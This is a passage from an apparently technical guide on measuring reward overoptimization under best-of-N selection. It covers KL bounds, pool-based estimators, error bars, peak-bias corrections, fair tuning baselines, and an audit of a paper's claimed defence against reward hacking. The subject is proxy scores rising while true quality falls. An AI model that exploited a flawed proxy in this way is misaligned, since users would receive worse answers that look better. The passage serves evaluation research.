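Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive an upper bound for scores between 0 and 1:

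KL ≤ log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−1/λ))).

The bound levels off at 1/λ as N grows, so it correctly shows that a cap exists, but it is too loose to use as an axis. With λ = 0.1 and N = 512, it gives 6.2 nats, while the true value in the rank example is at most 1.30. The standard formula gives 5.24 nats for ordinary BoN, so a plot based on the bound would show the softer method under more pressure than ordinary BoN. An earlier version of the paper, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), describes the bound as tight when λ is very small, but in that limit it equals log N, which is still almost 1 nat above the standard formula for large N.

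Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, provide a more useful measure. They prove that soft best-of-N at any N diverges no further from the model than the tilted distribution does. They also give an estimate that requires only the proxy scores:

KL estimate = log N − H,

where H is the entropy of the N selection probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For the four answers to the train question, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, setting λ = 0.2 gives selection probabilities of 2.0%, 5.5%, 24.9% and 67.6%. Their entropy is 0.85, so the estimate is 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 nats.

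Averaged over many sets of N answers, this estimate is an upper bound on the true divergence, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess may be closer to 0.15 nats. Phan and colleagues also tested the estimate on a model with eight possible outputs, where they could calculate the true divergence exactly. The estimate stayed close to the true value whether the high scores went to common or rare outputs. Aminian and colleagues' bound was the same in every case because it depends only on N, λ and the range of scores.

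The estimate is less accurate when λ is very small, because one answer then has nearly all the selection probability, H approaches zero and the estimate approaches log N. The standard BoN formula gives a better bound here. It applies to every method that returns one of N independent answers, because the probability of returning an answer from a given set can't exceed the probability that at least one of the N draws is in that set, and BoN reaches this limit for the top of its ranking. A team can therefore report whichever value is lower.

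#### Putting the methods on one plot

For a capped method, the team should hold N at a large value and vary the setting that controls the cap. Aouad and colleagues did this with tilting. They reweighted their existing BoN pools at different tilting strengths, so they needed no new answers or gold labels. They then calculated the gold reward and KL divergence of each weighted pool directly. Their KL calculation is the same as Phan and colleagues' estimate with N = 8,192.

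The team can then plot gold reward against attained proxy reward for both methods. If the two curves coincide, BoN with a smaller N can match the soft method using less compute. If the soft method has higher gold reward at the same proxy reward, its advantage does not come only from weaker selection.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Khattar and colleagues divided the scores by their typical spread before varying the softness at N = 75. They omitted this scaling in a later test that changed the weights on safety and task progress, so, as they point out, the sharpness of selection changed along with the weights.

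Adaptive methods need a different adjustment because N varies between prompts. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) draws a few answers to each prompt, estimates how much more proxy reward further samples would bring, and uses the rest of a shared sampling budget on the prompts with the largest expected gain. The paper compares this method with an equal allocation given the same total budget or 20% more. Average samples per prompt is the right axis for that comparison of sampling efficiency.

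Average N is a poor measure of optimization pressure when a method allocates samples adaptively. In one example, a sample succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on another. An equal split of 50 samples gives each prompt 25. The adaptive method tries 10 on each and, if only the second has had no success, gives it the remaining 30. This raises the expected number of prompts solved from 1.72 to 1.87, but the method may now select the harder prompt's answer from 40 samples instead of 25. If the scorer is unreliable on such prompts, true quality could start to decline at a lower average N than under equal allocation. A plot for an adaptive method should therefore include the distribution of N across prompts, and the team should calculate proxy rank or KL for each prompt before averaging. If half the prompts get N = 10 and half get N = 190, the standard KL formula gives an average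 of 2.83 nats, whereas applying it to the mean N of 100 gives 3.62.

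## Estimating the curve and its uncertainty

The simplest way to measure a point on the curve is to run best-of-N many times and average the gold reward. This wastes answers, because each run at N = 512 needs 512 new ones, which aren't reused to measure the curve at N = 256. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021), a paper on a question-answering model that searches the web, describes an estimator that calculates every point from one pool of answers per prompt. Gao et al. and Coste et al. both used it.

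### From a pool to a plotted point

1. Draw a pool of S independent answers to each prompt, where S is at least the largest N on the plot.
2. Give every answer a proxy score and a gold reward.
3. Sort the pool by proxy score. The i-th lowest answer gets the weight C(i−1, N−1)/C(S, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
4. Multiply each gold reward by its weight and add up the results. The same sum with proxy scores gives the proxy curve.
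5. Average over prompts, counting each prompt equally.

Each answer's weight is the share of all C(S, N) N-answer subsets from which BoN would return that answer. BoN returns the i-th lowest-ranked answer only from subsets in which the other N − 1 answers all rank below it. Each subset is a random draw of N answers from the model, so the average over subsets is an unbiased estimate.

Suppose a pool has four answers whose gold labels, in order of rising proxy score, are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

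| Proxy rank | Gold label | Weight, N = 1 | Weight, N = 2 | Weight, N = 3 | Weight, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated gold reward** | | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.25** | **0** |

For large pools, the binomial coefficients are too big for ordinary floating-point numbers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by canceling factors before multiplying. Equivalently, one can start with the top answer's weight, N/S, and multiply the weight at each rank i by (i − N)/(i − 1) to get the weight at rank i − 1.

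Drawing many random subsets also works, but each subset must contain N different entries from the pool, because sampling with replacement biases the estimate. In the example, four draws with replacement miss the top-ranked answer 32% of the time, so the estimate at N = 4 is 0.31 instead of 0.

Studies should sample at the temperature that users will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behavior. In a BoN study, a lower temperature would also make the answers more alike and reduce the variation available for selection.

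The estimator does not correct errors in the gold reward. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate data, as their gold reward. It predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, but they expected its estimates to be too high at large enough N.

### Tied and noisy scores

The weights assume that no two answers have the same score, but ties are common. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored rewards in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and found that on average only 6% to 40% of the values in a pool were distinct, depending on the configuration.

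If the code leaves tied answers in the order they were stored, the curve depends on that order. Suppose the top two answers in the example, one correct and one wrong, are tied. If the wrong one is sorted last, the curve is still 0.50, 0.50, 0.25, 0. If the correct one is sorted last, it becomes 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 1. Shah and Li instead average the weights within each group of tied answers, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random and gives 0.50, 0.58, 0.50, 0.50.

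The total weight of a tied group is [C(E, N) − C(L, N)]/C(S, N), where L answers score below the group and E answers score at or below it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this count for repeated copies of one answer.

When proxy scores from a language model judge vary from call to call, using the same scores to select the winner and evaluate it inflates the proxy curve. With three scores per answer, Shah and Li's Holdout method selects a winner using the average of two, records the winner's third score, and repeats this with each of the other scores held out. The result describes a selector that uses two scores. They prove that no estimator using only those three scores is unbiased in general for a selector that uses all three, but one fresh score for the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible.

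### When N approaches the pool size

At N = S there is only one subset, so the estimate for each prompt is the gold reward of a single answer. Precision starts to fall well before N reaches S. The last column below gives the number of equally weighted answers that would produce about the same noise, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| N, with S = 512 | Weight of the top answer | Effective answers per prompt |
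|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 512 |
| 8 | 1.6% | about 120 |
| 64 | 12.5% | about 15 |
| 256 | 50% | about 3 |
| 512 | 100% | 1 |

The estimates at large N are still unbiased, and averaging over many prompts reduces their noise. But each prompt provides the least information at the right end of the curve, where a decline would usually appear. A pool four times the largest N gives about seven effective answers per prompt at that N. If that takes too much compute, using more prompts also helps.

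Precision falls even faster when gold labels are scarce. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the curve from one gold label per prompt, using the unlabeled pool to find the labeled answer's proxy rank u. Without ties, the label's weight is N·u^(N−1), the same density as in the derivation of the KL formula. At N = 256, the weight is about 20 for an answer at the 99th percentile and practically zero at the 90th, so nearly all the information comes from the few prompts whose labeled answer ranks near the top.

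One way to reduce noise in the estimated curve is to add a model that predicts gold rewards and use the real labels to correct its errors. In one synthetic test, the resulting 95% interval was still almost nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N = 8. Using the predictions without the correction gave very narrow intervals that never contained the true value.

### Prompts, answers and proxies

A curve could have come out differently with other prompts, other sampled answers to the same prompts, or another training run for the proxy. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the curve. The uncertainty it measures depends on what the team resamples.

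| Source of uncertainty | What reduces it | Bootstrap over answers | Bootstrap over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | More prompts | Leaves it out | Includes it |
| Sampled answers | Larger pools or more prompts | Includes it, but unreliably near N = S | Includes it |
| Trained proxy | More training runs | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

Miller's method for ordinary evaluations shows how much the first row can matter. In his illustration, the model's accuracy varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance of a single answer's label is 1/6. We can apply these values to BoN at N = 64, with 500 prompts and about 15 effective answers for each:

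- Standard error from sampled answers: √(1/6 ÷ 15 ÷ 500) = 0.5 points
- Standard error from the choice of prompts: √(1/12 ÷ 500) = 1.3 points
- Combined standard error: 1.4 points

A bootstrap over answers would give a standard error of roughly 0.5 points, about a third of the combined figure. Treating all 256,000 answers in the study as independent observations would understate the error even more, giving 0.1 points at N = 1, where accuracy is 50%.

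A bootstrap over answers is also unreliable at the right end of the curve. When a resampled pool is as large as the original, it omits the top answer 37% of the time and contains duplicates of others. It can never include a rare, overrated answer that is missing from the original pool. Yu and colleagues used three bootstrap runs, which is too few to estimate a standard error precisely.

#### Calculating the standard error

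The subset estimator gives one value per prompt at each N, and the correct standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of prompts. This accounts for variation from sampling both prompts and answers, because each value already contains the noise from its own pool. Shah and Li likewise treat a prompt and its complete pool as one unit. Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but useful for more complicated statistics.

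Questions about the same passage, or translations of the same question, do not provide independent evidence. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the covariance between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, it was about three times the ordinary standard error. In a bootstrap, the team should resample whole groups.

The choice of prompts matters only if the conclusion extends beyond them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. An interval that accounts only for variation in sampled answers is suitable for benchmark accuracy, but a claim that a method resists reward hacking is normally about generalized accuracy. NIST notes that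 two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

#### Uncertainty from the proxy and the judge

Adding prompts does not remove the uncertainty from training the proxy, because one training run affects all the prompts together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that this is why the usual noise formula, the average variance per question divided by the number of questions, fails for training seeds. If retraining typically moved the whole curve by 2 points, the combined standard error in the example would rise from 1.4 to 2.4 points, and no number of prompts could bring it below 2.

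The differences between Coste and colleagues' proxies suggest that retraining can even change a curve's shape. To support a claim about a way of training reward models, rather than about one published model, researchers need to train several proxies, and the number of proxies is an important sample size.

Using an LLM judge as the gold reward adds another source of uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored factors such as the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt. With more data, the ordinary confidence intervals became less likely to contain the true value, because they narrowed without accounting for these factors. Repeating the gold evaluation with a few different judges and prompts would show whether the curve's shape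 depends on them.

### Comparing points and methods

Two points on a curve estimated from the same pools share their prompts and many of their answers, so their errors are correlated. For example, an unusually easy set of prompts raises the whole curve. A fall between N = 64 and N = 512 can therefore be real even if the error bars overlap. To check, the team should subtract one value from the other for each prompt and calculate the standard error of the mean difference.

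Suppose there are 500 prompts, the per-prompt values have a standard deviation of 0.40 at both values of N, and their correlation is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 points if the two estimates are treated as independent and 1.1 points if they are paired by prompt. A fall of 3 points is therefore unremarkable under the first calculation (1.2 standard errors) but fairly strong evidence under the second (2.7).

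Evaluators can use the same numbers to plan how many prompts to use. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 1,250 prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends this kind of power analysis in its best-practice guidance for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

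Comparisons between selection methods benefit in the same way. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Pairing and averaging over many answers reduce this to 2 to 4 points.

Pairing can help even more when comparing two selection methods than when comparing two language models, because both methods can choose from the same answers. On any prompt where they return the same answer, the difference is zero. Suppose that at N = S, a new method is right and ordinary BoN wrong on 35 of 500 prompts, and the reverse happens on 15. The new method leads by 4 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the methods were instead tested on separate sets of 500 prompts and scored 64% and 60%, the standard error would be 3.1 points. For studies with more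 than two methods, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's formulas.

#### Intervals for the whole curve

An ordinary 95% interval applies to one N chosen in advance. A team that looks along the curve for the best N needs intervals that hold at every point simultaneously. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate lower bounds of this kind for the improvement over N = 1:

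1. For each prompt, subtract the value at N = 1 from the value at every other N.
2. Multiply each prompt's deviation from the average improvement by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, using the same number at every N to preserve the correlations.
3. Average the results over prompts at each N, divide by the standard error there, and record the largest value.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the multiplier for the standard errors.

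The multiplier would be about 1.64 for a single point and 2.57 for ten independent points. For ten correlated points, it lies between the two. If no lower bound is above zero, the selection rule keeps N = 1.

### Why the observed peak is too high

The highest point on a measured curve is subject to the winner's curse, just like the highest-scored answer in a pool. Suppose the true curve is flat and the team measures it at ten values of N with independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. The highest measurement is then 1.54 standard errors above the truth on average. The final point is unbiased, so the expected degradation from the peak to the final point is also 1.54 standard errors. With a standard error of 2 points, noise alone produces an apparent fall of 3.1 points on average.

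Correlation between the points reduces this bias, because errors that move the whole curve do not affect which point is highest. If every pair of points has a correlation of 0.9, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), which reduces it to 0.49 standard errors, or about 1 point in the example. Real pools are less regular, because neighboring points are more strongly correlated than distant ones and the noise grows with N.

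The peak is always at least as high as the final point, so degradation can never be negative, and averaging it over several datasets does not remove its upward bias. Bootstrapping does not remove the bias either, because every resample has its own inflated peak.

Splitting the prompts does remove it:

1. Divide the prompts into two random halves, keeping related prompts together.
2. Find the N with the highest gold reward on the first half.
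3. On the second half, subtract the gold reward at the largest N from the gold reward at the chosen N.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

On a flat curve, the expected result is zero, and individual results can be negative. If the curve has a real peak, the N chosen from the first half may be slightly to one side of it, so the method tends to underestimate the true degradation a little. Splitting each pool of answers instead of the prompts would be less effective, because both halves would contain the same prompts, and if those prompts happened to favor a particular N, they would do so in both halves.

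A clear decline is still easy to detect. Schweisthal and colleagues measured GSM8K accuracy using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test prompts. With the small reward model OASST-RM-2.1, accuracy peaked and then fell for all three language models they tested, while the proxy score kept rising.

### What an average over prompts can hide

A flat average does not mean that selection has no effect. In the following invented example, half the prompts improve and half collapse.

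| | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving half | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Collapsing half | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A user who mostly asks the second kind of question would be much better off without selection.

Curves for individual prompts show such differences most directly, but they are noisy. With 15 effective answers, a prompt's estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points when the true value is 50%, and at N = S the estimate can only be 0% or 100%. It is useful to plot a few dozen individual curves from especially large pools, and to group all the prompts into three to five difficulty bands.

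A team should sort prompts into difficulty bands using labels that existed before the experiment or answers that it leaves out of the curves. Otherwise, a prompt whose pool happens to contain many correct answers would land in an easy band, and its accuracy at N = 1 would be too high for the same reason. Selecting prompts because their curves fell is even more misleading, since noise alone would give that group a falling average. To study those prompts, the team should identify them with one half of each pool and plot their curves with the other half.

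Splitting the pools also shows how much the true effect of selection varies between prompts. For each prompt, the team calculates the change from N = 1 to a larger N separately in each half of the pool. Noise from the sampled answers is independent between the halves, so the covariance of the two changes across prompts estimates the variance of the true changes. In the invented example, half of the prompts each gain 30 points by N = 512 and the other half each lose 30, so the covariance would be about 0.09, giving a standard deviation of 30 points. If selection had no effect on any prompt, the covariance would be close to zero. The larger N can be at most half the pool size, and ideally much less.

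## Summarizing a curve by peak, final and tuned accuracy

Papers usually reduce each curve to one or two numbers so that readers can compare methods. Each of these numbers reflects a different assumption about how the user picks N.

| Figure | How the user picks N | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak accuracy | Knows the best N in advance | How good could the method be with a perfect choice? |
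| Final accuracy | Runs the largest N | What happens if someone scales up without checking? |
| Accuracy at tuned N | Chooses N on labeled validation prompts | What can a practitioner expect to get? |
| Area under the curve | Picks N without knowing the curve | How good is the method across the whole range? |

Degradation is what a user loses by running the largest N instead of the best one.

The area under the curve is easiest to interpret when divided by the width of the range, which gives the curve's average height. This average depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of N counts equally, while on a linear axis from 1 to 512, the values above 256 make up half the range, so the average mostly reflects large N. The average also hides the curve's shape, since a curve that stays at 50% has the same average as one that steadily climbs from 30% to 70%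 and falls back to 30%. If a team knows how often its users run each N, an average weighted by those frequencies is more useful than the plain area.

### How the end of the sweep changes the figures

A toy example from Khalaf and colleagues has an exact formula for its curve, so we can see what happens when a sweep stops at different points. The proxy reward x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gold reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). Gold reward therefore rises with proxy reward up to about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The expected gold reward of BoN is

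V(N) = N / (C(N + 12)(N + 13)),

where C ≈ 0.0294 scales the best possible answer to a gold reward of 1. V(N) is highest at N = 12 and N = 13, which tie at 0.68. The next table summarizes this one curve for three sweeps over powers of two.

| Largest N | Peak | Final | Degradation | Average height (log axis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
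| 512 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

With the same model and scorer, a team that stopped at N = 16 would report no overoptimization, while a team that stopped at N = 512 would report an almost total collapse. Only the peak is the same across all three sweeps, because they all go past it. Degradation figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both sweeps end at the same N. Final accuracy is most informative when the largest N is one that someone might use in practice.

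### An audit of the caution results

The caution paper by Yu and colleagues is a good test case because it reports peak accuracy, final accuracy and degradation for every method in its main comparison. Their penalty for unfamiliar answers works as follows:

1. Take the internal representation that the reward model produces after its first ten layers, and keep those layers fixed.
2. Train a second network to reproduce that representation, using up to 5,000 answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions.
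3. For each new answer, measure the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The difference should be small for answers like those in the training set and large for unusual ones.
4. Multiply the difference by a weight λ, subtract it from the reward model's score, and select the answer with the highest result.

Training requires prompts but no correctness labels. The method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where a similar prediction error is a bonus that encourages a system to explore unfamiliar situations.

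In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers, and a small reward model trained on data from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) scored them. N took each power of two from 1 to 512. The test sets were GSM8K, BigBench-Hard and MATH-500, which is harder than GSM8K. The second network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two sets test whether caution transfers to unfamiliar tasks.

#### The headline gains

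For the combined score, which uses both the reward model and caution, Yu and colleagues report a gain on GSM8K of 4.2% over the baseline's peak and 15.5% over its final accuracy. Both are relative gains, and we can reproduce them from the accuracies in the paper's main table:

- 82.6 / 79.3 = 1.042
- 82.6 / 71.5 = 1.155

The 4.2% figure compares the two methods' peaks. The 15.5% figure compares the new method's peak with the baseline's final accuracy, which amounts to choosing N perfectly for the new method and carelessly for the baseline. Here are the four possible comparisons, in percentage points.

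| | Baseline at its peak (79.3%) | Baseline at N = 512 (71.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score at its peak (82.6%) | +3.3 | +11.1 |
| Combined score at N = 512 (81.1%) | +1.8 | +9.6 |

The like-for-like gains are 3.3 and 9.6 points. Judging by the 1.8-point difference, a user who ran the combined score at N = 512 without tuning N would still do slightly better than one who had found the best N for ordinary BoN.

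The same subtraction for all three test sets gives a more mixed picture.

| Test set | Combined score, peak | Combined score, final | Caution only, peak | Caution only, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +3.3 | +9.6 | +2.0 | +8.8 |
| MATH-500 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| BigBench-Hard | +1.2 | +9.3 | +5.6 | +20.4 |

On MATH-500, the 0.8-point gain at the peak is smaller than the combined score's reported margin of error of 1.0 point. On both MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, selection works better without the reward model than with it, so caution is replacing a bad scorer there rather than making it safe to optimize.

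#### The claim of steady improvement

Yu and colleagues write that with caution, accuracy on GSM8K improves "monotonically" over all the values of N they considered. A curve that rises at every step ends at its peak and so has zero degradation, but their table lists a degradation of 1.5 points. If the curve had risen throughout, 82.6% would also have been the final accuracy, and the 15.5% gain would have been a fair comparison of final values.

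The drop may be noise, because an observed peak tends to be too high. Three of the paper's tables appear to include the same configuration, with slightly different results.

| Comparison in the paper | Peak (%) | Final (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 82.6 | 81.1 | 1.5 |
| Penalty weights (λ = 0.8) | 82.1 | 81.0 | 1.1 |
| Network designs | 82.2 | 82.2 | 0 |

These numbers are consistent with a curve that rises and then levels off. They do not establish a rise at every N, because apparently identical set-ups differ by a point or more, which is larger than many of the steps in such a curve would be.

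#### How the researchers chose the settings

The paper gives the penalty weight λ as 0.2 in the text of an appendix and 0.8 in the table of settings. The value used is more likely to be 0.8, because in a separate comparison of weights, λ = 0.2 gave almost no gain, with a peak of only 79.5% and a final accuracy of 72.5%. In that comparison λ = 1 means caution alone, so λ seems to be caution's share of the total weight and not a simple multiplier. Weights from 0.6 upwards all gave similar peaks, between 81.3% and 82.1%.

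Yu and colleagues do not describe a separate set of prompts for choosing λ or N. They also compared six network designs and five depths. They compared the depths on 100 GSM8K problems, where accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish most of the depths. If the test questions influenced any of these choices, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. The baseline had no comparable settings to adjust, although they gave it the best of three reward models.

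#### Low scores on the harder test sets

Accuracy on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard is surprisingly low for a model that solves most of GSM8K, and selection is not the main cause. At N = 1 there is only one answer to return, so all three scoring rules have the same accuracy, which cannot exceed the lowest of their three peaks. The model therefore scored at most 11.5% on MATH-500 and 17.3% on BigBench-Hard before any selection. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few options, so random guessing should easily beat the baseline's final accuracy of 1.7% and would probably beat 17.3% too.

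Failures to extract the answer could explain scores this low. The GSM8K instructions ask the model to put its final number after four hash signs. In the paper's examples, the three answers that the reward model overrated all lack this marker, while the three that caution preferred all have it. However, the overrated answers also contain mistakes in their working, so the examples don't show whether caution detects poor reasoning or missing markers.

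Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say that on easier problems, most answers contain the correct result but some do not follow the required format, and that caution filters those out. Training the second network on GSM8K answers would naturally have this effect if most of those answers end with the marker. The filtering would then be weak evidence that the method can resist a reward model's errors in general.

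Besides rescoring the stored answers with a more tolerant extractor, two inexpensive checks would help to separate the explanations:

- Compare accuracy at N = 1 with the developer's published score for the same model. A large shortfall suggests a problem with the prompt, the token limit or the extraction step.
- Add a baseline that discards answers without the marker and then runs ordinary BoN on the rest. If it matches caution, formatting accounts for the gain.

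#### What holds up

The 9.6-point gain in final accuracy on GSM8K is large. If the evaluation used all 1,319 test questions, it is nearly six standard errors, even without pairing the two methods by question, and the 3.3-point gain in peak accuracy is about two. Both peaks have some upward bias. Formatting may explain part of either gain, but measured accuracy at N = 512 clearly improved. Because the paper reports peak accuracy, final accuracy and degradation together, readers can find the mismatch in the 15.5% figure, which they couldn't have done from the headline gains alone.

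The paper's theory supports a narrower conclusion than its experiments do. It assumes that true quality and the proxy's error are unrelated and normally distributed, and in that case the gold reward from ordinary BoN never declines as N grows. If the two have equal variance, BoN achieves about 71% of a perfect scorer's gold reward at every N. The theorem shows that with caution, this share approaches 100% as N grows. This is a reason to expect caution to raise the curve, but it isn't evidence that caution prevents a decline.

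### Why tuned best-of-N is the baseline to beat

Drawing fewer samples is already a simple remedy for overoptimization. It needs no extra network and uses less compute per query. A new method is worth adopting only if it outperforms ordinary best-of-N at a well-chosen N, or matches that performance when nobody can choose N reliably.

One comparison by Yu and colleagues shows that a method can reduce degradation and still be worse than this remedy. They tested a version of caution in which the second network learns to imitate a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model.

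| GSM8K | Peak (%) | Final (%) | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 78.9 | 71.2 | 7.7 |
| With the random-network penalty (λ = 0.8) | 78.1 | 74.9 | 3.2 |

The penalty cuts degradation by more than half and raises final accuracy by 3.7 points. But it lowers peak accuracy by 0.8 points, so a user who had tuned N would gain nothing by adding it. Reporting only final accuracy and degradation in an abstract could make the penalty look like a successful defense against reward hacking.

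Yu and colleagues report that an earlier method by Huang, Block and colleagues kept accuracy from falling as N grew, but that it also had difficulty outperforming BoN at the best N for most combinations of language model and reward model.

Tuning N does not require many labels, because large mistakes are unlikely. Suppose a team is choosing between two values of N with true accuracies of 79% and 77%, and exactly one of them gives a correct answer on a quarter of prompts. With 200 validation prompts, the measured difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the team would pick the worse N about 29% of the time and lose 0.6 points of accuracy on average. With 1,000 prompts, those figures fall to about 10% and 0.2 points. If the worse N were 10 points behind, the team would almost always avoid it even with 200 prompts. Tuned accuracy should therefore be slightly below the true peak.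 A tuned result far below the observed peak suggests that the peak was mostly noise or that the validation prompts differ from the test prompts.

### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, is a more formal way to do this tuning. It needs a one-time calibration on a set of answers labeled with both proxy and gold rewards. The gold rewards could come from a language model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every query.

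HedgeTune first converts proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. It then treats N as a continuous number and sets the derivative of BoN's expected gold reward to zero. With Q(u) again standing for the average gold reward at rank u, this gives

∫ Q(u)(1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The algorithm solves this equation numerically and rounds the answer to a whole number. In the toy example, the solution is N = √156 ≈ 12.5, which lies between the two tied best values.

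A derivative of zero can also mark the bottom of a curve that falls and then rises. Khalaf and colleagues observed such curves with some of their proxies, so a team using HedgeTune should compare accuracy at the setting it returns with accuracy at both ends of the range. With a labeled pool, it is simpler to calculate gold reward at each N on the grid and take the highest value.

#### A variant with a random number of samples

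The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs BoN with that many samples. The average number of samples is μ + 1. When the proxy scores are ranks, the average rank of the selected answer is

1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ².

With 10 samples on average, Best-of-Poisson gives an average rank of 0.901, compared with 0.909 for ordinary BoN at N = 10. Its advantage is that, for a given average rank, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest that any method could achieve. This result concerns proxy reward only. Gold reward under Best-of-Poisson rises and falls much as it does under ordinary BoN, so μ needs tuning just as N does.

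#### What the experiments found

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the gold reward. Their proxy matched the gold reward except among the top-scoring 5% to 20% of summaries, depending on the test, where they reversed the order. They counted a selection as a success if its gold reward was at least 10% higher than that of a randomly chosen summary. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

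This comparison uses the best λ for the soft method at each N but runs ordinary BoN at the same N, even where that N is far past BoN's peak. The 10% gain therefore shows how much tuning λ helps a user who is committed to a large N, not how much the soft method improves on BoN at its best N.

Their more realistic experiment allows a fairer comparison. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label errors, using four random seeds for each combination. Each of the 32 proxies scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and AlpacaFarm's reward model supplied the gold rewards. When gold reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the same maximum as BoN and Best-of-Poisson, then stayed nearly level as N grew. With some proxies, gold reward fell from the start, so the best setting was no selection.

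With equal tuning, the soft method did not produce better answers than BoN. Its advantage was that drawing too many samples did little harm, though the user still had to generate them. Yu and colleagues likewise describe the improvement over standard BoN as limited.

The June 2025 version of the paper does not describe separate test prompts for these experiments, so its best settings are closer to observed peaks than to tuned results. The version Khalaf and colleagues published at NeurIPS adds tests on mathematics and reasoning.

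### Giving both sides the same tuning budget

New methods often need gold labels to tune their settings. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), for example, combines language models and reward models in a weighted ensemble and tunes the weights on a small set of gold-labeled samples. It reports better results than BoN with several reward models. If BoN did not have the same labeled samples for choosing N, some of the gain may come from the labels rather than the ensemble.

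A fair comparison has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into validation and test sets.
2. Use the same labeled validation answers to choose N for BoN and every setting of the new method, including its own N.
3. Fix those choices, run both methods on the test prompts using the same pools, and report the paired difference.
4. Report how many samples per prompt each method uses at its chosen setting.

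The new method may have many more settings than BoN. This does not bias the test result, because the test prompts are not used to choose the settings. But searching more combinations makes it easier to pick one that merely fits noise in the validation set, and this overfitting will show up as lower test accuracy for the new method.

To be safe, the team could choose λ and N on GSM8K training questions that it did not use to train the second network. To test transfer to BigBench-Hard, it should keep the GSM8K settings for both methods. Retuning only one method there would bring back the original imbalance.

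When a user has no gold labels, tuned BoN is unavailable, and caution has a real advantage because its training doesn't need them. Caution should then be compared with BoN at a small N fixed in advance and with a method that stops sampling early without labels. The team making this comparison should also fix caution's own settings, including λ, before it sees any labeled answers from the task.

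## Testing claims that a curve keeps rising or stays flat

Papers describe robust selection methods with phrases such as "monotonic", "does not degrade" and "mitigates reward hacking". These phrases can refer to four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence. All four apply only to the values of N tested.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Gold reward is higher at each N than at the one before | Every step's paired difference is clearly above zero |
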